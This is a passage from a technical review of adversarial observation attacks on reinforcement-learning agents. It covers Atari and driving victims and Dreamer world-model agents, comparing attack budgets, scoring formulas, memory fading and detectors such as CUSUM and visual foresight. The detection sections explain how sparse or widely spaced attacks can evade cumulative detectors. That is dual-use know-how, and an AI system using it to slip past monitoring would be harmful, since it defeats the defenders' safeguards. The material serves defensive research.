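Lin and colleagues use "uniform attack" to mean one that perturbs every time step. Li and colleagues describe theirs only as attacks "deployed in a uniform distribution" and credit it to Huang and colleagues, who did attack every step. But an every-step attack cannot score above 0.5, and the uniform attack in Li and colleagues' results scored 0.81 in Pong. To reach that score, its attack rate must have been at most about 38%, even with a perfect success rate and the greatest possible damage. Li and colleagues presumably spread the attacks over the episode without regard to the state of the game.

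*ATS-O2A* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by two of the three authors and others, supports this reading. It runs the uniform attack at several frequencies and averages the scores, which puts uniform timing at a disadvantage that depends on the frequencies included. If the frequencies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average score could not exceed 0.75, however effective the attacks were. The highest uniform score in the follow-up is 0.71.

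The uniform results of 2022 also provide the comparison with untargeted timing that the 25% result for the strategically-timed attack lacked. Uniform timing scored higher than the strategically-timed attack in Ms. Pacman and Fishing Derby with all three perturbation methods. Without the attack rates and returns behind these scores, however, we cannot tell whether the strategically-timed attack scored lower because its preference function selected worse moments or simply because it attacked too often.

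Scores from the two studies are not comparable, even for attacks with the same name. The strategically-timed attack with Carlini-Wagner perturbations scored 0.07 against a DQN in Pong in the 2022 study and 0.82 in the 2023 study. The 2023 score measures long-term damage as the loss from the victim's normal return rather than from an upper bound. An attack that does nothing therefore no longer gets credit, but that credit was only 0.04 in Pong, so most of the difference must come from other settings.

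The follow-up also contains a case in which the score reverses the order of the damage. With the fast gradient sign method, these were the results for a DQN in Space Invaders that normally earned 719:

| Attack | Victim's lowest return | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Strategically timed | 145 | 0.36 |
| Uniform | 260 | 0.47 |
| ATS-O2A | 310 | 0.51 |

The returns are the lowest each attack achieved, while the scores are averages over attack frequencies, so the two columns do not describe exactly the same runs. Still, a reader would not guess from the scores alone that the attack in the first row could do the most damage.

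### Training on the score

The learned adversary in the 2022 study has an advantage over its rivals because it is trained on the same measure used to evaluate it. The strategically-timed attack is not designed to achieve a high success rate or a particular balance between attack rate and damage. In a fairer comparison, the strategically-timed attack's threshold would be set separately for each game to maximise the same score, and all the attacks would then be tested on new episodes. Li and colleagues do not state which thresholds they used.

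The training reward also differs from the final score, so an adversary that learns to maximise the reward may not achieve the best score. The adversary receives the running total as its reward at every step and learns to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. Because the running total is usually positive, the adversary loses future reward when the game ends. With a steady reward of 0.8 per step and the study's discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum for a game that never ends is 80. In a game with a limited number of lives, an adversary may therefore earn more reward by keeping the victim alive but preventing it from scoring than by making it lose quickly.

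The penalty for an attack also depends on when it happens. An attack raises the attack rate by ten percentage points at step 10 but by only a tenth of a point at step 1,000. The adversary's input includes the screens but not the counts of attacks and successes that determine this penalty, so the same choice on the same screen can lead to different rewards.

The published formulas round each ratio down to one decimal place. If the training program did the same, any attack rate below 10% counted as zero, and the adversary had no incentive to reduce it from 9% to 4%. The Pong cases use unrounded percentages, so the program may not have rounded either.

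### Damage at each budget

Plotting a curve of damage against budget avoids choosing a weight. The curve shows the damage at one attack, two attacks and so on, so readers can look up the damage at the budget that matters to them. In 2017, Lin and colleagues plotted the victim's reward against the attack rate, and Huang and colleagues plotted it against the perturbation size ε.

Such curves can cross. On the five-step road, the curves for the action-value adversary and the adversary that ranks immediate losses cross between two and three attacks. A single score would rank one adversary above the other without showing that the order depends on the limit on attacks.

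An attack has at least two budgets, strength and frequency, so one curve is not enough to describe its effect. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of robustness tests, varies the two separately for PPO agents on the four-legged robot Ant. One experiment changes the strength of attacks on the robot's actions but keeps them 50 steps apart. The other fixes the strength and compares attacks every 50 and every 100 steps. These experiments cannot show whether a weak attack becomes dangerous only when it is frequent, which would require testing every combination of strength and frequency, at least on a coarse grid.

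Sun and colleagues tested their diffusion attack, SHIFT, at several attack frequencies. It significantly reduced the victim's reward even at low frequencies, and reduced it further at higher ones. These results are more useful than the every-step result alone because they show that the attack does not depend on controlling the whole episode.

Theory can provide an upper limit for such a curve. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an adversary that attacks during the first $K$ steps and then stops. If an attacked step can add at most $c$ to the expected cost, counting its later effects under normal behaviour, the total increase is at most

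$$c\,\bigl(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{K-1}\bigr)=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 9.6$c$ for 10 steps, 63$c$ for 100 and 100$c$ for an attack that never stops. The limit rises smoothly and flattens out, but the damage below it can still jump, as it does at the fourth attack on the five-step road.

### A curve that stops rising

*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) calculates a curve for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker interferes with training. The victim knows about the attack and the probabilities with which the attacker falsifies what the victim learns. In one test, a robot moves in its intended direction with probability 0.8 in some worlds and 0.2 in others. The attacker randomly chooses which kind of world the robot trains in, so the robot learns nothing from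 training about the world in which it will have to act.

The curve comes from a smaller example with three states, three actions and two equally likely sets of transition rules, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The attacker shows the victim $X_2$ with probability $p_1$ when $X_1$ is true, and $X_1$ with probability $p_2$ when $X_2$ is true. These deceptions cost 1.5 and 2, and the average cost must stay below a budget $B$:

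$$0.5\cdot1.5\,p_1+0.5\cdot2\,p_2<B.$$

Lu and colleagues measure the harm by regret, the value the victim loses compared with an agent that knows the true rules. Regret rises with the budget up to 0.711, then stays at about 44.3% of the value without an attack.

The curve stops there because the victim can ignore what the attacker shows it and choose the policy that works best on average across the two sets of rules. That policy has a regret of 3.84 here, so no attack can cause more. The attacker would need an average cost of at least 0.75 to make the false rules completely uninformative, but the regret reaches its maximum at 0.711 because the remaining information is already too weak to change the victim's best policy.

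A budget of 0.711 cannot be converted into a number of attacked steps, because it is an average over many training runs and one deception can involve falsifying every observation in a run. The fixed victims in the other studies cannot respond by ignoring their observations, so their curves flatten for other reasons, such as when a Pong victim has already lost every point. In both settings, a tester who reports only the damage at a large budget will miss how small a budget would have done the same damage.

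*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tests learners whose rewards an attacker falsifies. A larger attack budget caused more regret for two standard learners, but a learner trained against a weaker attacker also became robust to a stronger one. A curve for a defended victim should therefore include the attack budget that the victim trained against.

### What a fair report should state

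The combined score leaves out the perturbation size ε, although a larger perturbation can raise both the success rate and the damage without affecting the attack rate. In the 2022 study, the total change to an example frame was 1.78 with the fast gradient sign method, 1.71 with projected gradient descent and 0.66 with the Carlini-Wagner method. These smaller changes may explain some of the Carlini-Wagner method's low scores. A report should give ε, the scale of the inputs, and whether ε limits the change to each pixel or to the whole image.

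It should also state the attack rate, the average and largest number of attacks per episode, and any limit that the tester enforced.

A paper should give damage in the task's own units, next to the victim's return without an attack. If the attack aims to cause accidents, the paper should also say how often they happen. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives the rate of safety violations per step and the share of episodes that end early, because a more dangerous attack can cause fewer violations in total. For example, a robot that breaks a safety rule in 10% of 1,000 steps commits 100 violations. If an attack raises the rate to 50% but the robot falls after 100 steps and the episode ends, the total drops to 50.

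The last item is the adversary's access to the victim, including what it needed to prepare. The learned adversary of 2022 reads the victim's parameters and trains against it for up to ten million steps. The 2023 attack needs even more access at run time. Before each perturbation, the adversary compares what the victim would do next with and without it, and cancels it if the next action would be the same. The published procedure makes this comparison by carrying out both actions from the same state. This is easy in a simulator that can restore a saved game, but impossible with a moving car unless the adversary can predict the results.

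## Occasional attacks on agents with memory

For most of the victims discussed so far, a false observation matters only if it immediately causes a wrong action. An agent with a longer memory can also retain the false information, so an attack that doesn't change the agent's action at one step may still change a decision several steps later.

World-model agents have such a memory. A Dreamer agent, the most studied kind, keeps an internal state that summarises what it has seen. At each step, a learned model predicts the next internal state from the previous one and the last action, then corrects the prediction using the new camera image. The same model generates imagined episodes, which the agent uses to train its policy and a critic (a network that estimates the state value). The policy and critic take only the internal state as input. Some other world-model agents also use their predictions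 to plan while they act.

An agent's memory could help an adversary that attacks only occasionally, because a false image may distort decisions long after the attack. It could also hurt the adversary, because later true images may outweigh the false one.

### How long a false observation lasts

A one-number memory shows both effects:

$$h_t=\rho\,h_{t-1}+x_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation, $h_t$ the internal state, and $\rho$ the share of the old state that the agent keeps. If an adversary adds 1 to a single observation, the state is wrong by $\rho^k$ after $k$ more steps:

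| Steps after the attack | Error at ρ = 0.5 | Error at ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 45 | practically 0 | 0.10 |

At ρ = 0.95 the error takes about 14 steps to halve, but the memory also holds more true observations. If every true observation is 1, the state settles at $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 2 at ρ = 0.5 and 20 at ρ = 0.95. The false observation therefore shifts the short memory by 50% and the long one by only 5%. A single attack on a long memory has a lasting effect, but it does harm only if that small shift changes a decision.

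Errors from repeated attacks accumulate, so an adversary that adds 1 at every step eventually causes an error of 2 at ρ = 0.5 and 20 at ρ = 0.95. If it attacks every fourth step, the average error is a quarter of that in both cases. Between these attacks, the error falls from 1.07 to 0.13 in the short memory (ρ = 0.5), but only from 5.4 to 4.6 in the long one (ρ = 0.95). If the adversary alternates between adding and subtracting 1 at every step, the error in the long memory is only about 0.5, because each attack cancels most of the one before.

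In a real agent, the state has many components, and a matrix that changes from step to step replaces ρ. An error can fade quickly in some directions and last in others.

### Fading inside a network

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, measured the fading by altering the first observation that a small recurrent network received and tracking the error in its state over 30 steps. Parmar divided this error by the error of a memoryless network that received a fresh perturbation at the same step. The ratio was 2.26 after one step, 1.01 after two, 0.02 after five and about 0.0001 after ten, so the error shrank by more than half per step.

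Parmar calls an attack persistent if this ratio is far above 1 beyond the first step. The results do not meet that definition, although the paper presents them as support for persistent attacks. The altered observation lowered the total reward by less than 0.2%. However, the network had random weights, so it had not been trained to retain information.

In a second network, closer to Dreamer's design, the ratio started at 0.65 and was still between 0.02 and 0.08 up to step 15. After the first step this network ran on its own predictions, so no true observation could correct the error, and its persistence may not reflect a longer memory.

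Parmar also tested an actual DreamerV3 network, though only a debugging version with synthetic images. The ratio fell by a factor of 58 between the first and fifth steps, then by only about half between the fifth and tenth. Most of the error faded quickly, but about 1% lasted longer.

### Every second, fourth or sixth image

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures the damage in complete tasks. (This group is not the one that introduced the state-adversarial decision process.) The attacked agents, Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro, share one structure but learn to encode images in different ways. Ten of the 20 tasks use Meta-World robot arms, and the other ten come from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies walk, reach, catch or balance.

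The adversary has white-box access and computes each perturbation with one or ten gradient steps. It pursues one of five aims:

- move the action probabilities away from normal;
- make the actions more random;
- lower the critic's value estimate;
- push the internal state away from its true value;
- increase the disagreement between the predicted and the corrected state.

All five are short-sighted, since they consider only the current image.

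The frequency tests use four Control Suite tasks. The score is the average return over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.12, and a score of 1 means a return of 1,000. The table gives the mean score over the five aims. It also gives the loss as a share of the loss under attacks on every image, using the scores under random noise on every sixth image (0.96 and 0.95) as approximate scores without an attack.

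| Images attacked | R2-Dreamer: score | Share of full loss | Dreamer-InfoNCE: score | Share of full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 100% | 0.44 | 100% |
| Every second | 0.74 | 50% | 0.69 | 51% |
| Every fourth | 0.93 | 6% | 0.90 | 11% |
| Every sixth | 0.95 | 2% | 0.93 | 5% |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 56% | 0.64 | 62% |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 40% | 0.76 | 37% |

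Attacking every second image did half the damage of attacking every image, but attacking every fourth did only 6% to 11%. Each attack was much less harmful when three true images followed it. Dreamer and Dreamer-Pro show the same pattern. When the adversary increased the disagreement between predicted and corrected states, attacking every second image did 43% to 44% of the full damage, and attacking every fourth did 4% to 6%.

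Pushing the internal state away from its true value on every fourth image left R2-Dreamer with a score of 0.953, practically the same as random noise (0.954). If false information lasted in memory, this attack should have worked well even when used only occasionally. Lowering the critic's estimate worked best, with a score of 0.890, but it did only 14% of the damage that the same method did on every image.

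These numbers support fading for all four agents at every fourth and every sixth image, at least on average across perturbation sizes. The largest size, 0.12, counts for only a sixth of the score, so if the smaller perturbations did nothing, lowering the critic's estimate on every fourth image could have reduced R2-Dreamer's return by up to 430 points at 0.12.

The results for attacks on every second image support neither account. Zhang and colleagues take the substantial damage as a sign that the agent's internal state does not fully recover between attacks. But an agent without memory could also lose half as much if the adversary attacked half as often.

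They also attribute the greater damage from early attacks to errors stored in the internal state. Another explanation is that a simulated walker that falls over early loses later rewards, whatever it remembers. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise asks how much of the damage in this benchmark comes through a corrupted state. To find out, a researcher could compute the internal state that the true images would have produced during the attacked episode, and give it to the agent when the attack stops. Any immediate improvement would be due to memory.

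The result may not carry over to other kinds of memory. *Towards Safe World Models* reports experiments with TrojanWorld, an attack that relies on a trigger in the observations. After the trigger disappeared, R2-Dreamer and another agent, TD-MPC2, behaved differently from each other. TD-MPC2 takes only a limited number of recent observations as input, so a false image drops out after a fixed number of steps.

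### Perturbations that push in the same directions

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also start from dilution. They argue that a recurrent state smooths out isolated, rapidly changing pixel noise, so the effects of attacks that optimise one image at a time do not easily accumulate over a long episode. These attacks alter every image, but their perturbations may point in different directions and partly cancel, as in the example where the adversary alternately adds and subtracts 1.

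CIVA therefore builds all its perturbations from the same few patterns:

1. Before the attack, the adversary lets the victim run. For 600 images, it uses projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that lowers the critic's value estimate.
2. A singular value decomposition extracts the 32 patterns that best reproduce these 600 perturbations. An image has 12,288 pixel values, but 32 patterns account for over 95% of the perturbations' energy (the sum of their squared components).
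3. During the attack, the adversary mixes the patterns and adjusts only their 32 weights to lower the critic's estimate for the current image.
4. It blends the new weights $\alpha^*_t$ with the previous ones, $\alpha_t=0.75\,\alpha_{t-1}+0.25\,\alpha^*_t$, so the perturbation changes gradually.

The critic does not choose the victim's actions. Lowering its estimate can nevertheless change them, because the policy reads the same internal state.

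Wang and colleagues attacked DreamerV3 in a walking task, in Pong, and in Crafter, a survival game with rewards for achievements. Each perturbation could change a pixel value by up to 24/255. The adversary left the first 200 steps alone and then altered every image up to step 1,000. The entries are the victim's returns:

| Attack | How it perturbs | Walking | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
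| None | – | 952 | 21 | 10.1 |
| MAD | Changes the action probabilities, image by image | 935 | 7 | 8.1 |
| UAP-RL | Uses one fixed perturbation for all images | 731 | 18 | 7.1 |
| PA-AD | Uses a trained adversary | 787 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Illusory | Lowers the action value but stays close to a plausible image | 795 | 16 | 8.1 |
| DAPGD | Separates the action distributions, image by image | 773 | 19 | 9.1 |
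| CIVA | Mixes 32 shared patterns | 704 | 3 | 7.1 |

CIVA did the most damage in walking and Pong and tied with UAP-RL in Crafter. The baseline results support the dilution argument in walking but not in Pong. In walking, UAP-RL, whose fixed perturbation cannot cancel itself, came second, while MAD, which treats each image separately, had almost no effect. In Pong, MAD came second and UAP-RL was weak.

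Further tests on the walking task show which parts of CIVA matter. The complete attack reduced the return by 26%. The reduction was only 7% with 32 random patterns, and 13% when the adversary used no patterns or blending and searched all pixels separately for each image. It was 5% when the patterns came from the victim's reward predictions instead of its critic. The critic estimates the long-term return, whereas the reward prediction covers a single step, so this comparison suggests that the attack works better when its patterns reflect more than the immediate reward.

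Blending over time added no damage. Without it, the perturbations changed almost three times as much from one image to the next, and the reduction was 27%. If dilution were the main obstacle, the steadier, blended perturbations should have done more damage. The shared patterns may already have prevented most of the cancellation, but a simpler explanation is that they direct the search towards what the victim is sensitive to.

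Two details weaken the comparison with the baselines. The paper describes PA-AD's trained adversary as outputting the pixel changes directly, as SA-RL's does, without PA-AD's director and actor. It also describes its results as averages over five episodes, with no measure of spread, but all seven Pong averages are whole numbers and all seven Crafter averages end in .1. Averages over five varying episodes would rarely show this pattern, so each figure may reflect fewer than five distinct outcomes.

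### Regular intervals and better timing

The attacks in ARB4WM removed roughly half of the return when applied to every image, while CIVA removed 26% in walking. These figures are not comparable because the victims, tasks and perturbation sizes differ. CIVA also leaves the first 200 steps unattacked, and ARB4WM found early attacks more harmful than later ones. CIVA's results concern how perturbations on successive images should fit together. It does not test how often an adversary needs to attack, and neither study applied the shared patterns to every fourth image.

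The timing of attacks at regular intervals also doesn't depend on what the victim is doing. In Kos and Song's 2017 Pong test, well-timed perturbations did much more harm than a similar number of evenly spaced ones. If the agent has memory, even spacing also keeps the gaps between attacks as long as possible, which gives the internal state the most time to recover. An adversary allowed to alter 250 of 1,000 images could instead use them in a few unbroken runs, each starting when the walker is already off balance. This might do more damage than altering every fourth image, which had poor results.

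The adversary could also choose perturbations for their later effect. *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (2026), an earlier paper by most of the ARB4WM group, describes a Temporal Enhancement Attack that optimises over several images, and claims that the attack uses the model's memory to amplify single-image perturbations. ARB4WM only pushes the agent's state away from the true one, whereas Rathbun and colleagues steer R2-Dreamer towards a particular false state in a reaching task. Testing the Temporal Enhancement Attack or this steering method on every fourth image would show whether the fading is due to the agents or to perturbations chosen only for their immediate effect.

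## Whether fewer attacks are harder to detect

Stealth is the main reason researchers give for attacking only a few steps. Lin and colleagues argue that an adversary who alters every observation is more likely to be caught. Sun and colleagues, who devised the critical point attack, write that an agent can easily detect and correct false inputs if there are too many. Neither paper tests its attack against a detector. Whether the argument holds depends on the kind of detector and on what the defender does after an alarm.

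### One flagged frame among the false alarms

Some detectors examine each frame separately. If such a detector flags an attacked frame with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it flags at least one of $k$ attacked frames with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If a detector has a 50% chance of catching each attack independently ($p=0.5$), its chance of catching at least one is 50% with one attack and 97% with five. An adversary therefore evades detection much more often by cutting five attacks to one, but gains little by cutting a hundred to five. Assuming independence favours the defender, because a detector that cannot recognise a certain kind of perturbation may miss all five attacks.

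The formula also ignores false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal frames produces about four false flags in 400 frames, and at least one in 98% of unattacked episodes. A defender who stopped the agent at every flag would stop nearly every episode. Suppose the defender waits for ten flags instead:

| Attacked frames out of 400 | Chance of flagging at least one of them | Chance of ten or more flags in total |
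|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 97% | 9% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With five attacks, the detector nearly always flags at least one, but the defender seldom notices because the total number of flags looks normal. The defender would almost never notice a single attack. The last row uses the 25% attack rate of the strategically-timed attack. At that rate, the attack would be no harder for this defender to detect than attacking every frame.

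### Detection rates for single frames

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) measures how often its detector recognises a single attacked frame. The detector uses the curvature of the policy network's loss around the observation. An adversary searches for a nearby input that changes the victim's action, and the search tends to end where the loss curves differently than it does around normal frames. The detector estimates the curvature from one gradient and two policy evaluations, then compares it with values from an unattacked run.

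The detector found between 69% and 100% of attacked frames across seven Atari games and six perturbation methods, with its threshold set to flag 1% of normal frames. It found over 99% of fast gradient sign perturbations in every game, but only 71% to 99% of Carlini-Wagner perturbations. An older detector, designed for image classifiers, never found more than 12% of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations. When the adversary also tried to escape detection, the new detector found only 38% to 85% of them.

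The strategically timed and critical point attacks both use the Carlini-Wagner method, whereas the original every-step attack by Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method. The sparse attacks may therefore be harder to detect partly because of how they compute each perturbation, and an every-step adversary could also use the Carlini-Wagner method.

In Pong, the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner perturbations was 85%. If that rate also applied to the critical point attack, which needs two attacks per point, the detector would flag at least one of the two in 98% of cases. The adversary makes 42 attacks in the roughly 1,400 frames of a lost match. The detector would raise about 36 true flags and 14 false ones, compared with only 14 flags in an unattacked match of the same length, so the attack would be easy to recognise over a whole match even though it looks sparse over one point.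 The one-step attack in TORCS would add at most one flag to about four false ones.

### Comparing the observed frame with a predicted one

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector that uses the frames before the current one. A network predicts the current frame $\hat x_t$ from earlier frames and the actions the agent took. The detector then runs the agent's policy on both the observed frame $x_t$ and the predicted one, and measures how far the action probabilities differ:

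$$D_t=\sum_a\bigl|\pi(a\mid x_t)-\pi(a\mid\hat x_t)\bigr| .$$

If $D_t$ exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the frame and the agent acts on the prediction instead. Earlier frames may also be perturbed, but the adversary designed those perturbations to fool the policy, and they have little effect on the prediction network.

The tests covered DQN agents in Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pacman. For each game, the prediction network trained on a million frames. The adversary did not know about the detector and attacked each frame with probability one half, changing pixels by at most 0.003. Perturbations that left the agent's action unchanged did not count as attacks. The detector compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images, though the paper gives precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks found) only as curves.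 In a further test in Pong, detection improved as the frame predictions became more accurate.

Precision measured when half the frames are attacked is a poor guide to precision when attacks are sparse. Suppose a detector finds 90% of attacked frames and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If half of the frames are attacked, 99% of its flags are correct. If one frame in 400 is attacked, only 18% of the same detector's flags are correct. Lin and colleagues varied the attack rate from 0 to 100% in another experiment, but they measured the agent's reward, which stayed high even when the adversary attacked a large share of the steps.

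Yen-Chen Lin is the first author of both this paper and the one on the strategically-timed attack, yet the detector's tests use randomly chosen steps instead of the timing rule, which may select the steps that are easiest to detect. To make the agent prefer its least-preferred action, the adversary has to close the gap between that action's probability and the most-preferred action's. This gap is the preference function $c(s_t)$, and the changes to the two probabilities must add up to at least that much. A successful attack therefore makes $D_t$ at least $c(s_t)$, provided the predicted frame gives the correct action probabilities.

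With perfect predictions, a detector with a threshold just below the timing rule's threshold $\beta$ would catch every successful attack. When the victim has almost no preference between actions, a perturbation can reverse its choice while barely changing $D_t$, but such an attack usually does little harm. Real predictions contain errors, so the defender may have to set a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. Only an experiment can show how much of the defender's advantage would remain.

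### Evidence that builds up and drains away

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises earlier detectors for judging each step by its own score and ignoring the history of scores.

 *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* recommends sequential tests, which combine the scores over time. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

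$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\mu-\kappa).$$

Here $e_t$ measures how unusual step $t$ is, $\mu$ is its normal average, and $\kappa$ is a small allowance that makes $g_t$ fall back towards zero when nothing unusual happens. The detector raises an alarm when $g_t$ reaches a set level. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, describes CUSUM as suitable for lasting changes but possibly less effective for brief anomalies.

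Suppose an attacked frame raises $e_t$ by 3, the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm level is 8. Without noise, one attack raises the total to 2.5, which falls back to zero over the next five frames. Attacks on consecutive frames cause an alarm at the fourth attack. Attacks on every fourth frame cause one at the seventh attack, on frame 25. Attacks on every sixth frame never cause an alarm, because the total returns to zero before the next attack. Detection therefore depends on the spacing of attacks as well as their number, so an attack rate alone does not show how visible an attack is. The wide spacing that hides an attack here may also weaken it, as it did against the world-model agents in ARB4WM.

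Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the evidence depends on the attack rate. Their adversary takes control of a system and sends the agent feedback from an imperfect model of it. The agent averages the differences between this feedback and what its learned action values predict. If the adversary attacks a share $\nu$ of the time, detection is guaranteed in the long run, without false alarms, when

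$$\nu\,\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon ,$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest shift in value that the adversary's modelling errors cause, and $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the error in the agent's action values. An adversary that attacks a quarter of the time leaves a quarter of the evidence, so the agent's values must be four times as accurate. If their error shrinks with the square root of the training data, that takes sixteen times as much data.

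This is the clearest theoretical support for the stealth argument. Because $\nu$ is a long-run share, three attacks in an endless run give $\nu=0$, so the guarantee does not cover them. The simulations use a random walk with eleven positions and do not vary $\nu$.

### A detector that watches the agent's actions

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) introduces AD³, which detects attacks by looking for unusual sequences of actions and does not use the images. It learns how likely each action is to follow another from 12 unattacked episodes, then uses another 24 episodes to set a threshold for how far an episode can differ from normal. In Pong, it collects actions for 400 steps, then checks over a 200-step window whether the current episode exceeds that threshold.

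AD³ detected all five attacks on all three kinds of agent in Pong without errors, over ten episodes each. In Freeway, it missed half of the attacked episodes in one case, although the adversary perturbed observations throughout. In some episodes, the perturbations changed only 20% to 30% of the actions. For this detector, the number of changed actions matters more than the number of altered frames, so an attack that perturbs every frame but often fails to change the action can be harder to detect than a less frequent attack that usually succeeds.

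AD³ had difficulty with Breakout because attacked games ended after as few as 112 steps, so it had to decide before its estimates had settled. For a DQN agent, about three in ten alarms were false under four of the attacks. According to the paper, less frequent attacks should be harder to detect but less harmful. It leaves attacks on a limited number of states for future work. Wu and colleagues also list low-frequency attacks and short tasks as weaknesses of AD³.

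More recent experiments do not appear to fill this gap. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests two detectors on 1,000 separate attacked states per method, so its results do not account for how often attacks occur. Tests of the diffusion attack SHIFT and tests in *Robust Gymnasium* vary the attack frequency, but they measure return, not detection. Sun and colleagues also ran two automatic detectors on SHIFT, but they list the results by attack method, not by attack frequency. A useful experiment would fix the false-alarm rate per episode and plot detection against the number of attacks, for both well-timed and random attacks.

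### Whether the alarm comes in time

In the TORCS example, the car is in danger three steps after the attack. At ten steps per second, that would leave 0.3 seconds, too little for a person to take over. Even a fast sequential detector could be too late. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports average worst-case delays of 3, 5 and 8 samples for three versions of CUSUM, and a delay of 14 in one scene. These detectors look for unusual traffic, not attacks, but they have the same trade-off between speed and false alarms. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) eases this trade-off by adjusting the alarm threshold to the driving situation, which shortens the delay without more false alarms.

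A sustained attack can leave the defender more time to respond. In Pong, AD³ cannot raise an alarm until nearly step 600. At about 67 steps per point, the victim may have lost nine points by then, but the match isn't lost until it has lost 21. In the 2021 experiments, suspending the game after an alarm prevented all losses by a DQN agent. The agent with visual foresight kept playing and lost all ten games under two of the five attacks.

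The time available to detect an attack depends on how quickly the task can go wrong, so even an attack at every step may not be detected in time. In the driving experiments by Fan and colleagues, the adversary that attacked at every step usually caused a collision after about 17 steps. A detector that needs hundreds of steps would miss that attack, just as it would miss one with only two or three interventions.

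Visual foresight avoids the delay because it replaces a suspicious frame before the agent acts. A false alarm does little harm if the predicted frame is accurate, so the defender can respond to every flag instead of waiting for ten. If the detector catches half of the attacked frames, an attack that needs only one wrong action still succeeds half of the time. The attack that causes the crash on the five-step road needs four wrong actions in a row, so it would succeed in only one episode out of 16. Against this defence, an adversary benefits from needing fewer successful attacks, even if the defender never realises it is under attack.

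A detector can also help after an accident, when the defender knows which frames to examine. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, the chance of at least one false alarm in the ten frames before a crash is about 10%, compared with 98% over 400 frames. A single attack that nobody could have recognised during the drive may therefore be fairly easy to find in the recording.
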